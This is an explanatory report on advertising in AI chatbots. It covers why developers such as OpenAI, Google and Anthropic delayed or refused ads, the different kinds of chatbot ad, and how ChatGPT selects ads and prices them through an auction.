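# Advertising inside AI chatbots: why developers held back, and how reputational risk shapes what they release

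## How chatbots are paid for and where advertising now appears

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. The most capable models come from a small group of companies called frontier developers. They include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Most people use these chatbots for free. Free online services usually carry advertising, but for the first few years most chatbots did not. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT. By October it offered them in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of ads.

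### What an answer costs, and who pays for it

Showing an existing web page to one more visitor costs its owner almost nothing, but a chatbot has to generate each answer afresh. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the developer's computers run a large calculation on specialised chips for each one. A long answer therefore costs more than a short one. Answers also cost more late in a long conversation, because the model has to process what came before, and on hard problems, where the model may write pages of working before it replies.

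A single answer is still cheap, but chatbots are expensive to run because they produce so many. ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, roughly 29,000 a second, according to PPC Land (2026). It had some 700 million weekly users that August and has more than 1.2 billion now.

The vast majority of ChatGPT's weekly users are on the free tier (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*). OpenAI says it offers free access because its mission is to make AI widely available, and there are also commercial reasons. People like to try a chatbot before they subscribe, and a developer that charged everyone would probably lose many users to rivals that did not. So developers limit free use instead of ending it. ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's cheapest paid plan, came with ten times as many messages, file uploads and generated images as the free tier.

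OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the company's sources of income as consumer subscriptions, offerings for businesses, metered access for programmers, and advertising. In January 2026, its American subscribers paid $8 a month for Go, $20 for Plus or $200 for Pro. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and built its business on advertising, now also sells plans that include AI features, at $2.99 to $499 a month, according to Bell's *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* (2026). By mid-September, Meta had 15 million subscriptions and free trials combined, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Meta rolls out paid AI subscriptions across its social apps*.

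Business contracts work much like subscriptions, except that an employer pays for its staff. With metered access, programmers connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API) and pay by how much they use it, so the developer's income rises with its costs. A flat subscription brings in the same amount regardless of use, so a very heavy user can cost the developer more than the monthly fee.

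Advertising revenue comes from third parties that want the user's attention. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its ads had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Spread over a billion weekly users, that is about $1 per user per year, compared with $240 from a Plus subscriber, so it takes roughly 240 users to match one subscriber. The comparison is somewhat unfair to advertising, because ads had reached only about 40 countries by then, most of them only recently.

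The last source is commission. When someone buys through the chatbot, the seller pays a share of the price, so the money comes from sellers, as it does with advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) lists several shopping tools that make this possible, including OpenAI's Instant Checkout, Microsoft's Copilot Checkout and Perplexity's Instant Buy.

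Some chatbot developers already had large advertising businesses. Google took in $54.2 billion from search advertising in the second quarter of 2025, and Microsoft's advertising business brings in more than $20 billion a year. Both can offer existing advertisers space around AI answers through campaigns they already run. OpenAI had to build an advertising business from nothing while paying its AI bills, and The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* describes the ads as a way to help cover those bills.

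### The kinds of chatbot advertising

Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe with chicken and rice, and a stock cube maker has paid to reach people like them.

The mildest form of chatbot advertising is the **separate ad**, a labelled ad that appears beside or below the answer and isn't written by the model that answers. If a user asks for a recipe, the model writes the same recipe it would have written without the ad. Below it, the user sees a box marked as sponsored, with a picture of stock cubes and a link. ChatGPT's ads take this form.

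The promotion can also appear in the recipe itself. Step three might tell the user to crumble in one of the company's cubes, identified by brand name, "for a deeper flavour". Promotion like this, written into the text of the answer, is an **in-answer ad** whether or not the developer labels it, though a label is more awkward to design for half a sentence than for a box.

In **sponsored steering**, the model favours the paying company's product in what it recommends or how it describes the options. This need not look like promotion, since every sentence may be true and the suggestion may be a good one. For example, if a user asks which cooking stock to buy, the model might list the sponsor's first and mention salt only when describing the competitor's. It might also suggest risotto over fried rice because risotto needs stock.

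Qiu and Mei offer a definition that makes the differences more exact. They treat commercial influence as the gap between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the context, such as the conversation so far. The symbol π is the commercial intervention (here, the stock company's deal), and ∅ means no intervention. The "do" marks a deliberate change to the system, as in an experiment, with everything else held the same. If the model would name this brand in 2 of every 100 such recipes without the deal and in 30 of every 100 with it, the influence is 28 percentage points.

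A separate ad should score zero when the formula is applied to the recipe's text, because the recipe stays the same even if the box beside it advertises stock cubes. OpenAI promises this under the name "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence what ChatGPT says. Steering is hard to catch because the formula compares two recipes, and a user in a single conversation never sees the one that the model would have written without the deal.

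The definition of steering requires that the developer be paid. It excludes a chatbot that favours its own developer's products with no outside sponsor, and a seller that rewords its product pages so that chatbots pick them up more often but pays the developer nothing. All three practices could look identical to the user, but Qiu and Mei separate them because the remedies differ: disclosure for paid influence, competition law for a company that favours itself, and better security against outside manipulation.

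In a fourth case, the chat itself contains no promotion, but the company uses it to target ads elsewhere. A user who asks for a recipe might see an ad for stock cubes in a social media feed the next day, because the company that runs both services has recorded an interest in cooking. Meta, the main example, has said it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the ads they see across its platforms.

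*Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that Google changed its privacy policy in October 2026 so that material from a user's Gmail, Photos and Drive can shape the ads in its AI search once the user has connected those services. This is personalised targeting, which chooses ads using past chats, memory or other records about the user. Contextual targeting uses only the current conversation. For example, if a user asks about chicken and rice, the system looks for advertisers who sell food.

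A newer format, a small chatbot inside the ad, is harder to fit into these categories. Google offers advertisers a "brand agent" that answers questions using the advertiser's own website. OpenAI began testing similar agents, sponsored by businesses, with some American advertisers in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026). If the agent opens only when the user taps a labelled box, it is still a separate ad, but the user is now talking to two chatbots in one sitting, and only the one in the ad represents the stock company.

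### Who shows advertising in late 2026

Google needs three entries because it runs three services. AI Overviews are summaries that its models write at the top of ordinary search results. AI Mode is a conversational version of Google Search. The Gemini app is a standalone chatbot and the closest rival to ChatGPT.

Google introduced ads in AI Overviews before AI Mode, starting in the United States in October 2024 and adding eleven more countries in December 2025. The advertising analysis firm Adthena checked 25,000 searches in November 2025 and found ads in the overviews of only about 13 (0.052%). Google says ads in AI Mode may appear "below and integrated into" responses. This is closer to advertising within the answer itself than anything in ChatGPT, but the ads are still separate from the text the model writes.

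The Gemini app has no ads yet. In December 2025 Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, denied a report that they were coming and wrote that there were "no current plans to change that". PPC Land's *Google denies Gemini ads despite advertiser briefings on 2026 rollout* reports that readers immediately picked apart that wording. By April Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, was open to the idea. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism then found a job listing from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, for an engineering director to build ads into the app. The listing calls for models that combine clues from several messages to tell when a user might want to buy something, according to Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*. It also calls for paid content to be clearly distinguishable. After the Bureau got in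 touch, Google changed the job title from "GeminiApp Ads" to "GeminiApp Monetization" but did not change the description. Google has given no launch date for the ads.

Microsoft's Copilot chatbot has shown sponsored listings below its answers since 2023, and Amazon is testing ads in its shopping assistant, Rufus, according to EMARKETER's *Google’s eyes long-rumored Gemini ad debut*. Perplexity, an AI search company, may be moving away from ads. It introduced sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024, and its head of advertising and shopping left nine months into the job. By May 2026, it was stating that advertisers could not pay to appear among the products it shows.

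| Service | Advertising | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Separate ads for Free and Go users; none on Plus, Pro or Enterprise | October 2026 (凤凰网) |
| Google: Gemini app | None yet; hiring to build them | December 2026 (Horne) |
| Google: AI Mode | Ads below and within responses; connected Gmail, Photos and Drive can shape them | October 2026 (Osmundson) |
| Google: AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the summary | May 2026 (Qiu and Mei) |
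| Microsoft: Copilot | Separate ads below the answer, with a line explaining the link to the conversation | May 2026 (Qiu and Mei) |
| Meta: Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed in chats; chats may target ads on Meta's platforms | May 2026 (Qiu and Mei) |
| xAI: Grok | No advertising product documented | May 2026 (Qiu and Mei) |
| Amazon: Rufus | Testing ads | Spring 2026 (EMARKETER) |
| Perplexity | Product listings and checkout; no paid places among the products | May 2026 (Qiu and Mei) |
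| Anthropic: Claude | None, by public pledge of February 2026 | May 2026 (Qiu and Mei) |

The entries from the spring deserve some caution, given how far Google moved in twelve months. They also rest on what companies have chosen to publish. Still, the pattern is fairly consistent. Where ads exist, they are labelled and separate from the model's own words, and Qiu and Mei knew of no working system whose developer had disclosed an open auction for places inside the generated text. Sponsored steering does not appear in the table because no developer says it does this, though one that did would have little reason to announce it.

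Search engines and social networks had shown long before 2026 that advertising can pay for a free service used by billions of people. Most chatbot developers still held back from it for a long time, even though every free answer cost them money. The reasons they gave have a lot to do with trust. When OpenAI went ahead, Anthropic made OpenAI's ads the target of its first Super Bowl campaign, within days of its own pledge. Reputational risk is the expected loss of users, staff, customers or political goodwill if a product decision draws public criticism. The wider question is how fear of that loss affects what developers decide to release, and which harms it does nothing to reduce.

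## Why developers held back from advertising

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known statement against chatbot advertising in a talk at Harvard on 1 May 2024. SmarterX's *Sam Altman Said He 'Hates Ads.' Now They're Coming to ChatGPT* reports that he said he hated ads, found mixing them with AI "uniquely unsettling", and thought of them as "a last resort for us". The catalogue entry for the recording, Start Here's *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University*, dates the talk to May, but Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) puts it in October 2024.

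Altman said that ads had given the early internet a business model but pulled the company's incentives away from the user's. This is a conflict of interest, because the best answer for the user may not be the one that earns the developer the most. A developer funded by subscriptions does well when its answers are good, but one paid by a hotel chain may earn more by sending people to that chain's hotels. Altman's alternative was to have richer people pay for ChatGPT so that others could use it for free. Even at Harvard, he did not rule out ads, Windows Central reported.

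### How Altman's position softened

OpenAI had left open the possibility of advertising from the start. In May 2023, Senator Cory Booker asked Altman at a hearing whether OpenAI would ever run ads to earn a return for its investors. "I wouldn't say never", Altman replied, according to *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He said OpenAI might want to use ads to serve people it could reach no other way, but that he liked subscriptions. Shortly before, Senator Jon Ossoff had warned him about companies that depend on screen time and design their products to hold children's attention. Altman answered that OpenAI tried not to design for engagement and had no advertising model that encouraged it to. He also said that the company was so short of chips that "the less people use our products, the better". This second reason was practical rather than principled, and it was always likely to weaken as the chip shortage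 eased.

In March 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he disliked ads "as an aesthetic choice" and called advertising "a momentary industry" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). He liked that people who paid for ChatGPT knew that advertisers had not influenced its answers. He worried about a chatbot that would respond to questions by telling users to buy a certain product or go to a certain place on holiday. He thought OpenAI could pay for its computing without ads, but he also said he was sure that some form of ad would make sense for language models.

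OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Financial Times in December 2024 that the company was considering ads, then clarified that it had "no active plans" for them, according to *For whose sake*, a New York Times essay reprinted in DT Next. The Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI's executives were divided over the idea and that Altman was warming to it, according to Tech.co's *Are Ads Coming to ChatGPT?*.

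In Stratechery's March 2025 *Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About Building a Consumer Tech Company*, the business analyst Ben Thompson argued that a company hoping to serve billions of people had to sell advertising, and that OpenAI was already late in doing so. He said most people will not pay for software that makes them more productive, even when it is clearly worth the money. If advertisers pay instead, he argued, people use the product more and the company earns more from each of them. He also thought people type so much into a chatbot that even crude ads would be well targeted.

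Altman said "I hope not" when Thompson asked whether serving consumers at scale meant advertising, though he added that he was not dogmatic. He was more excited about charging a lot for an automated software engineer than about earning "some number of dimes" from ads. He also raised the idea of a commission, perhaps 2%, when someone bought a product found through Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches many web pages and writes a report. He said OpenAI would never take money to change which products appeared.

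By June, Sam Altman said on OpenAI's podcast that he was "not totally against" advertising in ChatGPT. He thought ads on Instagram were "kinda cool", but expected that ads in ChatGPT would take a lot of care to get right (PC Gamer, *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman airs his thoughts on ads in ChatGPT*). He suggested that ads might go in a sidebar or footer, outside the model's answer. Barchart quotes him as saying that changing the answer to favour whoever paid more would be a "trust-destroying moment". He also said that any ad product would face a very high burden of proof.

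In October 2025, Altman gave at least three interviews that touched on ads. In Stratechery's *Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay and the AI Buildout*, he said Instagram had made him think that "maybe ads don't always suck", because it showed him things he liked and would never have found otherwise. He told the venture capital firm a16z that ads were "somewhat distasteful, but not a non-starter". He said that if a user asked which coffee machine to buy and ChatGPT recommended the one OpenAI was getting paid for instead of the best one, trust "would vanish".

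Sam Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that taking money to rank a worse hotel above a better one would probably be "catastrophic" for the user's relationship with ChatGPT. He thought taking the same cut from every hotel, with no effect on the ranking, was probably fine. Altman also argued that Google's search ads depend on Google doing badly, since nobody would need to buy a place above a result that was already the best answer. That can't be quite right, because a hotel that isn't the best answer has good reason to pay for a place above the one that is, and the better Google's results are, the more that place is worth to it.

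Altman never stopped objecting to paid answers, but he dropped, without refuting it, the broader objection he had made at Harvard, that advertising income sets a company against its users wherever the ads appear. Instagram had shown him things he was glad to buy, which shows that an ad can be good for the person who sees it, but not that a company selling ads still wants what its users want. He now argued that OpenAI would be deterred from corrupting its answers because trust in ChatGPT would collapse if it did.

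OpenAI's plans were also further along than Altman's public statements suggested. He told Cowen that OpenAI would probably try ads "at some point" and that he had no idea what one would look like on the page. By that month, the company was counting on $1 billion in 2026 from what an internal document called "free user monetization", according to Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot*.

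### The December 2025 delay and the app suggestions

On 1 December 2025, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" over the quality of ChatGPT. The Information broke the story, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed it with its own sources. The Wall Street Journal obtained the memo, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Fortune (2025) reported that the memo described "a critical time for ChatGPT". Altman wanted faster, more reliable and more personal answers. Google had released a strong new model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November. Altman worried about falling behind Google and Anthropic, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025).

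Altman postponed advertising, among other projects, in the memo. The delay probably did not reflect lingering reluctance about ads, because he also put off work on autonomous AI agents, which he had been looking forward to. According to Reuters' *OpenAI to improve ChatGPT and delay initiatives like advertising, report says* (2025), which relayed The Information's reporting, the memo also shows that OpenAI was already testing several types of ad, including some tied to online shopping. The company had not publicly acknowledged that it was working on ads.

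The same month, ChatGPT users began posting screenshots of what looked like ads in the app for companies such as Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, and the retailer Target. Some who saw them were paying subscribers, according to KnowTechie. OpenAI said they were recommendations for apps that other companies had built to run inside ChatGPT, not ads or tests of ads. Its leaders gave conflicting accounts over a weekend, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT*. Weatherbed reported that the chief research officer, Mark Chen, then agreed that anything that "feels like an ad" needed careful handling, said "we fell short", and announced that OpenAI had turned such suggestions off.

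If OpenAI's account is right, users had revolted against messages that no advertiser had paid for. Users could judge the messages only by how they looked, and OpenAI quickly backed down. But it gave up only that kind of message and kept its advertising plan. It announced real ads on 16 January 2026, less than seven weeks after the code red. Subscribers on Plus and higher tiers, who had the most obvious grounds for complaint, would not see any.

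### Anthropic's argument

The fullest case against chatbot ads is Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, the February 2026 essay that set out its pledge to keep ads out of conversations with Claude. Under the pledge, users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers will not influence the answers, and the answers will contain no product placement that the user did not ask for. This rules out separate ads, in-answer ads and sponsored steering. Anthropic does not object to advertising in general and runs campaigns of its own.

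Anthropic first argues that people tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box, which makes the conversations useful but also makes people easier to influence. It analysed conversations with Claude, using a method that it says keeps them private and anonymous, and found that an "appreciable portion" were sensitive or deeply personal, though it gives no percentage. Many others involved software engineering or hard thinking, where it expects ads to feel out of place. This is an incomplete argument against all ads. It supports keeping them away from someone describing a divorce, but it is a weaker reason to keep them away from someone comparing running shoes, and OpenAI had already said that it would not show ads near health, mental health or politics.

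When a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with no advertising income would go through possible causes, such as stress, habits or the bedroom, according to what might help. A developer that sells ads also has to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Often the two aims agree, since a new mattress may be just what the user needs, but when they conflict, the user has no easy way to tell. Paid entries in a list of search results can be marked, but a commercial motive is hard to see in a paragraph of advice. Anthropic objects partly because users would have to wonder about the motive even when the advice was sound.

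This example is a stronger argument against in-answer ads and steering than against separate ads. If the mattress ad below the answer isn't part of the model's input, the advice about sleep should be the same as it would be without the ad. Anthropic objects to separate ads because they create an incentive to increase how much time people spend with Claude and how often they come back. The most useful conversation might be a short one that settles the matter, but a company that sells ad space beside the conversation earns less from it than from a long one.

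Subscriptions also give developers a reason to encourage use, since people tend to cancel what they do not use. But a subscriber who gets a good answer in two minutes and leaves pays the same fee as one who stays longer, and costs less to serve. The incentive to prolong use is therefore probably much weaker than it is with advertising.

Anthropic also raises a worry specific to AI, that an advertising goal could have unpredictable results because developers do not fully understand how a model turns the goals set in training into specific behaviour. This could happen only if the goal reached the model, for instance if the developer trained it on a measure that rises with ad income. A developer could try to keep its advertising system separate from its model training, but whether the separation would last for years under revenue targets depends more on the company than on the model.

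Anthropic accepts that transparent ads, or ones that users choose to see, might avoid some of its concerns. It rejects those too because, in its reading of the history of ad-supported products, advertising incentives tend to expand once they become part of revenue targets and product development, and boundaries that were once clear become blurred. Most of the argument depends on this premise, since without it a small labelled ad below an answer about shoes looks fairly harmless.

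Anthropic cites no cases, but Google and Facebook are obvious ones. In 1998, while still at Stanford, Google's founders wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". In Facebook's early days, Mark Zuckerberg told Stanford's student newspaper that the company might not sell ads for a while because the service was so cheap to run. Both companies became advertising giants. According to DT Next, Facebook began using data on users and their friends to target ads in 2007, and went further under pressure from a downturn and then its stock market flotation. Business Insider describes a "deluge" of ads at Google, Facebook and Instagram after a few years without any.

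These examples show that advertising can spread, and that founders' early distaste for it is a poor predictor of what their companies will do. They can't establish how often it spreads, because these companies are among the most successful advertising businesses ever built, and products whose ads stayed modest are harder to recall. But the argument only requires that ads are likely to spread. A developer deciding whether to start advertising would reasonably take the later, heavier ads into account.

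Anthropic's pledge leaves room for a change of policy. The company writes that if it needs to revisit its approach, it will be transparent about why. In that respect the pledge resembles Altman's "wouldn't say never", although a reversal would be more embarrassing for Anthropic because it published its reasons at length and then mocked a rival's ads at the Super Bowl.

Anthropic looks forward to Claude handling purchases and bookings from start to finish, provided the user, not an advertiser, initiates them. It does not say whether it would take a commission. If it did, and some sellers paid a higher rate than others, the conflict of interest in the sleep example would arise again, even without ads.

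### Free access, and the price of abstaining

The main argument for advertising is that somebody has to pay for the users who can't. OpenAI made this argument in January, before Anthropic's essay appeared, when it announced that ads would help keep ChatGPT available "at free and affordable price points", according to Fortune (2026). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, argued that access to a capable AI assistant would determine whether the technology spread opportunity or deepened existing divides. In July 2025, only about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying for Plus or Pro, according to internal figures reported by The Information and cited by SmarterX.

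Anthropic says it widens access without ads. It has given AI tools and training to educators in more than 60 countries, started education pilots with several governments and offered charities large discounts. It keeps improving the smaller models behind its free version, and it may add cheaper plans. Much of this helps people chosen by Anthropic or its partners. A free tier that anyone can open on a phone reaches more people, and if ads pay for a much more generous one, people with little money benefit.

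The access argument does not remove the conflict of interest. Under OpenAI's plan, free users see ads and subscribers paying $20 a month do not, so any harm from the ads falls on the users they are meant to help. Better-off subscribers could subsidize everyone else, as Altman had wanted at Harvard, and so could income from businesses. OpenAI evidently decided that those sources were not big enough.

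A second reply is that Anthropic loses little by not showing ads. It earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, and most of its revenue comes from selling access to its models through an API, according to SmarterX. Its free users are a smaller part of its business than ChatGPT's are of OpenAI's. It may even gain, because "no ads" is a selling point once the market leader has them. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, predicted this when OpenAI announced its plans for ads. He also wondered whether Google and Anthropic, with no pressing need for the income, might let OpenAI go first.

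All this is a good reason not to treat the pledge as proof of unusual virtue, but it has no bearing on whether the argument about the sleepless user is sound. The suspicion is also incomplete, because companies choose their customers. Anthropic calls its business model a choice with trade-offs and accepts that other AI companies might reasonably decide differently. A developer that chooses to sell mainly to businesses can afford to refuse ads, whether or not it made the choice for that reason.

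### Microsoft, Google and Perplexity

Microsoft showed little of this reluctance. It released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and by mid-May Bing was showing ads based on what users typed, according to B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads*. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, the OpenAI model that also powered the paid version of ChatGPT.

Microsoft sold ads in its chatbot while OpenAI, which had much the same technology at the time, told the Senate that it preferred subscriptions. So the technology was not what held OpenAI back. Microsoft already had advertisers, a sales operation and a search page where people expected sponsored results. Its chatbot was also a way to win searches from Google, whereas ChatGPT was a standalone product that people confided in.

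Google held back only in the Gemini app and sold ads in its AI search results. In December 2025 it denied that ads were coming to Gemini, but the denial was about current plans, not principle. In January, Olson (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* that Google was preparing ads for its chatbot.

The most likely explanation is that Google could afford to wait because it had income from search ads, and that an app without ads was a good way to attract users from ChatGPT. But the search business also gives Google a reason to put ads in Gemini. Each shopping question that someone takes to Gemini instead of Search moves from a page where Google can sell ads to one where it cannot, so the lack of ads costs Google more as the app becomes more popular.

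Perplexity tried ads early and then backed away. Advertisers paid to sponsor one of the suggested follow-up questions under an answer. The ads didn't change the answer, but they encouraged users to ask the sponsored question next. Concern about trust could explain the retreat, but so could poor ad sales, since Perplexity had far fewer users than Google to offer advertisers.

### Principle and commercial convenience

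OpenAI dropped several of its objections to advertising when circumstances changed. Outsiders can observe changes like these, but they can't tell which reasons mattered most inside these companies.

In 2023 OpenAI was short of chips, so extra use by people who paid nothing was a burden. It also had nobody to sell ads. It later hired people who knew the business, including Kevin Weil, a product chief who came from Instagram. Ben Thompson thought the biggest obstacle was the staff, who had joined a research lab, not an advertising company. He pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg hadn't liked ads much either but had found someone else to run them. Seven months later, Sam Altman told Tyler Cowen that he was good at not doing things he didn't want to do, and that Fidji Simo would work out what the ads should look like.

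OpenAI had hoped that commissions might bring in money from shopping without the drawbacks of ads. Cowen argued that OpenAI could never charge much more than its cheapest rival, because a user could ask the best chatbot to find a hotel and then have a cheaper, less capable one book it. Altman largely agreed that margins would fall, and said that hotel bookings were not the way to make money from the world's smartest model. Advertisers, by contrast, pay for views or clicks, regardless of where the user books.

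Fear of losing users to rivals is another commercial reason to hold back, but it can weaken as more chatbots adopt ads. The first to introduce them takes the largest risk, and once several have them, an unhappy user has fewer places to go. Two of Altman's objections survived in OpenAI's advertising plans. His objection to designing for engagement became a promise not to optimise for time spent in the app, according to SmarterX. The other became a rule against paid answers, which both principle and the fear of losing users support. When the talk show TBPN asked Altman about Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign, he replied that if OpenAI did what those ads depicted, people would "rightfully stop using the product", according to a transcript from StationLM. Users would have to find out first, though, and someone who asks for a coffee machine and gets a decent one cannot know which machine ChatGPT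 would have named if nobody had paid.

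## How an ad is chosen and placed in a conversation

OpenAI promises that nobody can pay to change what ChatGPT says. Whether it can keep that promise depends partly on how its software picks an ad and when it brings the ad and the answer together. Most of what outsiders know about this process comes from OpenAI's own help pages for users and advertisers and from an engineering post, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, published on its *Engineering* page on 21 October 2026.

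### Who can see ads

Free and Go accounts are the only ChatGPT accounts that can show ads. OpenAI also excludes any that it identifies as belonging to people under 18, according to its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*. To identify them, OpenAI uses the age on the account and, where available, a model that predicts age from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person uses it and what they talk about. People who are logged out have no account to check, so OpenAI shows them only ads that suit all ages.

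Free users can switch ads off in the settings if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers don't have this option, even though they pay. To avoid ads, they have to upgrade or return to the free plan and switch ads off there. Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update ChatGPT's memory, have no ads on any plan.

### From the conversation to a list of candidates

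Suppose an eligible user planning a wet weekend in Wales asks how to keep a tent dry. Two messages earlier, she mentioned that her old tent leaks and that she has about $200 to spend. A search engine that matched ads to the word "tent" would not use most of these details.

ChatGPT's ad system looks for suitable ads in two ways, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), which summarises the engineering post. In the first, it turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, then looks for ads with similar embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. Comparing the conversation with every ad would take too long, so the system uses an index that finds near matches quickly but can miss a better one.

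In the second, a language model that OpenAI has trained further for this job interprets the chat and nominates ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom "orchestrator" that follows what the user wants over several turns, so the leaking tent and the $200 could both affect the choice of ad. EconoTimes adds that an auction tool, not the model, sets the price and the placement.

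Advertisers influence the matching through the ad's title, text and linked web page. They can also write "context hints", which describe conversations where their product might be relevant. A tent maker might write "people planning camping trips in bad weather". The hints guide the matching, but they aren't exact keywords and don't guarantee that the ad will appear in any particular conversation, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, its help page for advertisers.

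Loose matching can put ads in conversations on irrelevant topics. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT was placing ads and getting clicks at a reasonable rate, but that "the problem came after the click".

Next, the system checks each candidate ad for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Further filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, spread the advertiser's budget over time and remove duplicates. A final check can block an ad that looks inappropriate or arrives too late to display.

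### Conversations that carry no ads

OpenAI bans ads near conversations about personal health, mental health and politics. The January version of the rule said "health" instead of "personal health". OpenAI's guardrails are also meant to keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable contexts, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Separate rules cover who can advertise. OpenAI bans political ads altogether but accepts some health and financial companies that meet strict criteria. A pharmacy might therefore qualify as an advertiser but still be unable to show ads in a conversation about somebody's symptoms.

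Software can keep ads out of a conversation about depression only if it recognises the topic, and OpenAI's help pages give no error rate for this. A hard case would be a man who has just lost his home and asks which tent is warmest. A filter that goes mainly by topic would probably treat this as a shopping question and allow the ad.

Some advertisers can give OpenAI "negative phrases" to avoid conversations they have their own reasons to stay out of. An airline, for instance, could avoid conversations about plane crashes. OpenAI is also developing trials with two outside firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, to evaluate whether an ad's surroundings suit the brand.

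### What personalisation adds

The settings have a main switch for personalised ads and another for past chats and memory. Users who turn personalisation off can still see ads, but the system is limited to contextual targeting and basic facts such as general location and language.

| Information the ad system may use | Personalisation off | On, without past chats and memory | On, with past chats and memory |
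|---|---|---|---|
| The current chat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General location and language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ads the user has hidden or clicked, and ad topics | No | Yes | Yes |
| Past chats and memory | No | No | Yes |

When personalisation is on, the "current chat" also includes ChatGPT's personalised replies. If ChatGPT remembers that the camper has a large dog and suggests a tent with a porch, the ad system can use that reply to choose an ad. OpenAI's promise allows answers to influence ads in this way, but not the reverse.

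Users can view and delete their ad history and the topics OpenAI has recorded for them, though OpenAI may keep deleted ad data for up to 30 days. A menu on each ad lets them hide it, report it or see why it was shown. Clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. Personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

### The auction

When several ads pass the filters, OpenAI chooses among them with what its advertiser page calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". It has not published the formula, so nobody outside the company can say how much relevance counts against money. The standard rule for search advertising is probably a fair guide. The early version ranked ads by bid alone, as Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2024), in *Sponsored Question Answering*, explain, and later versions added a measure of quality such as the predicted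 chance of a click:

score = bid × chance of a click

The highest score wins. The winner pays, for each click, the least that would still have beaten the runner-up:

price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's chance of a click

Suppose two advertisers want to reach the camper. Advertiser A, a large outdoor chain, bids $4 a click, and the system predicts a 1% chance that she will click its ad. Its score is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Advertiser B, a small tent maker, bids $2 but has a 3% chance, so its score is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. B wins and pays 0.04 ÷ 0.03, or about $1.33 a click.

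The rule can also earn OpenAI more money. Each time B's ad appears, OpenAI can expect 3% of $1.33, or about 4 cents. If it had ranked the ads by bid alone, A would have won and paid B's bid of $2 per click, for an expected 2 cents. In this example, OpenAI earns twice as much from the ad that the user is more likely to want. But an advertiser can still win with a less relevant ad if it bids enough. If A raised its bid to $7, its score would be 0.07, and it would win at $6 a click.

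Charging the winner less than its bid encourages advertisers to bid what a click is worth to them. If a click is worth $2 to B, B gains nothing by bidding $1.50, because it would still win and still pay $1.33. If it bid $1.20, it would lose a click it could have bought at a profit. This holds when there is only one place to win. With more than one, an advertiser can sometimes do better under the simple rule by bidding low and taking a cheaper place. OpenAI has begun testing several advertisers in the same ad unit, also with second-price auctions, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*.

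If only one advertiser is eligible, no competing bid raises the price, so it pays the minimum OpenAI sets. OpenAI therefore benefits from having more bidders. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported on two deals to bring them in. Advertisers use the two companies' software to set budgets, place bids and upload ads, while OpenAI still controls delivery.

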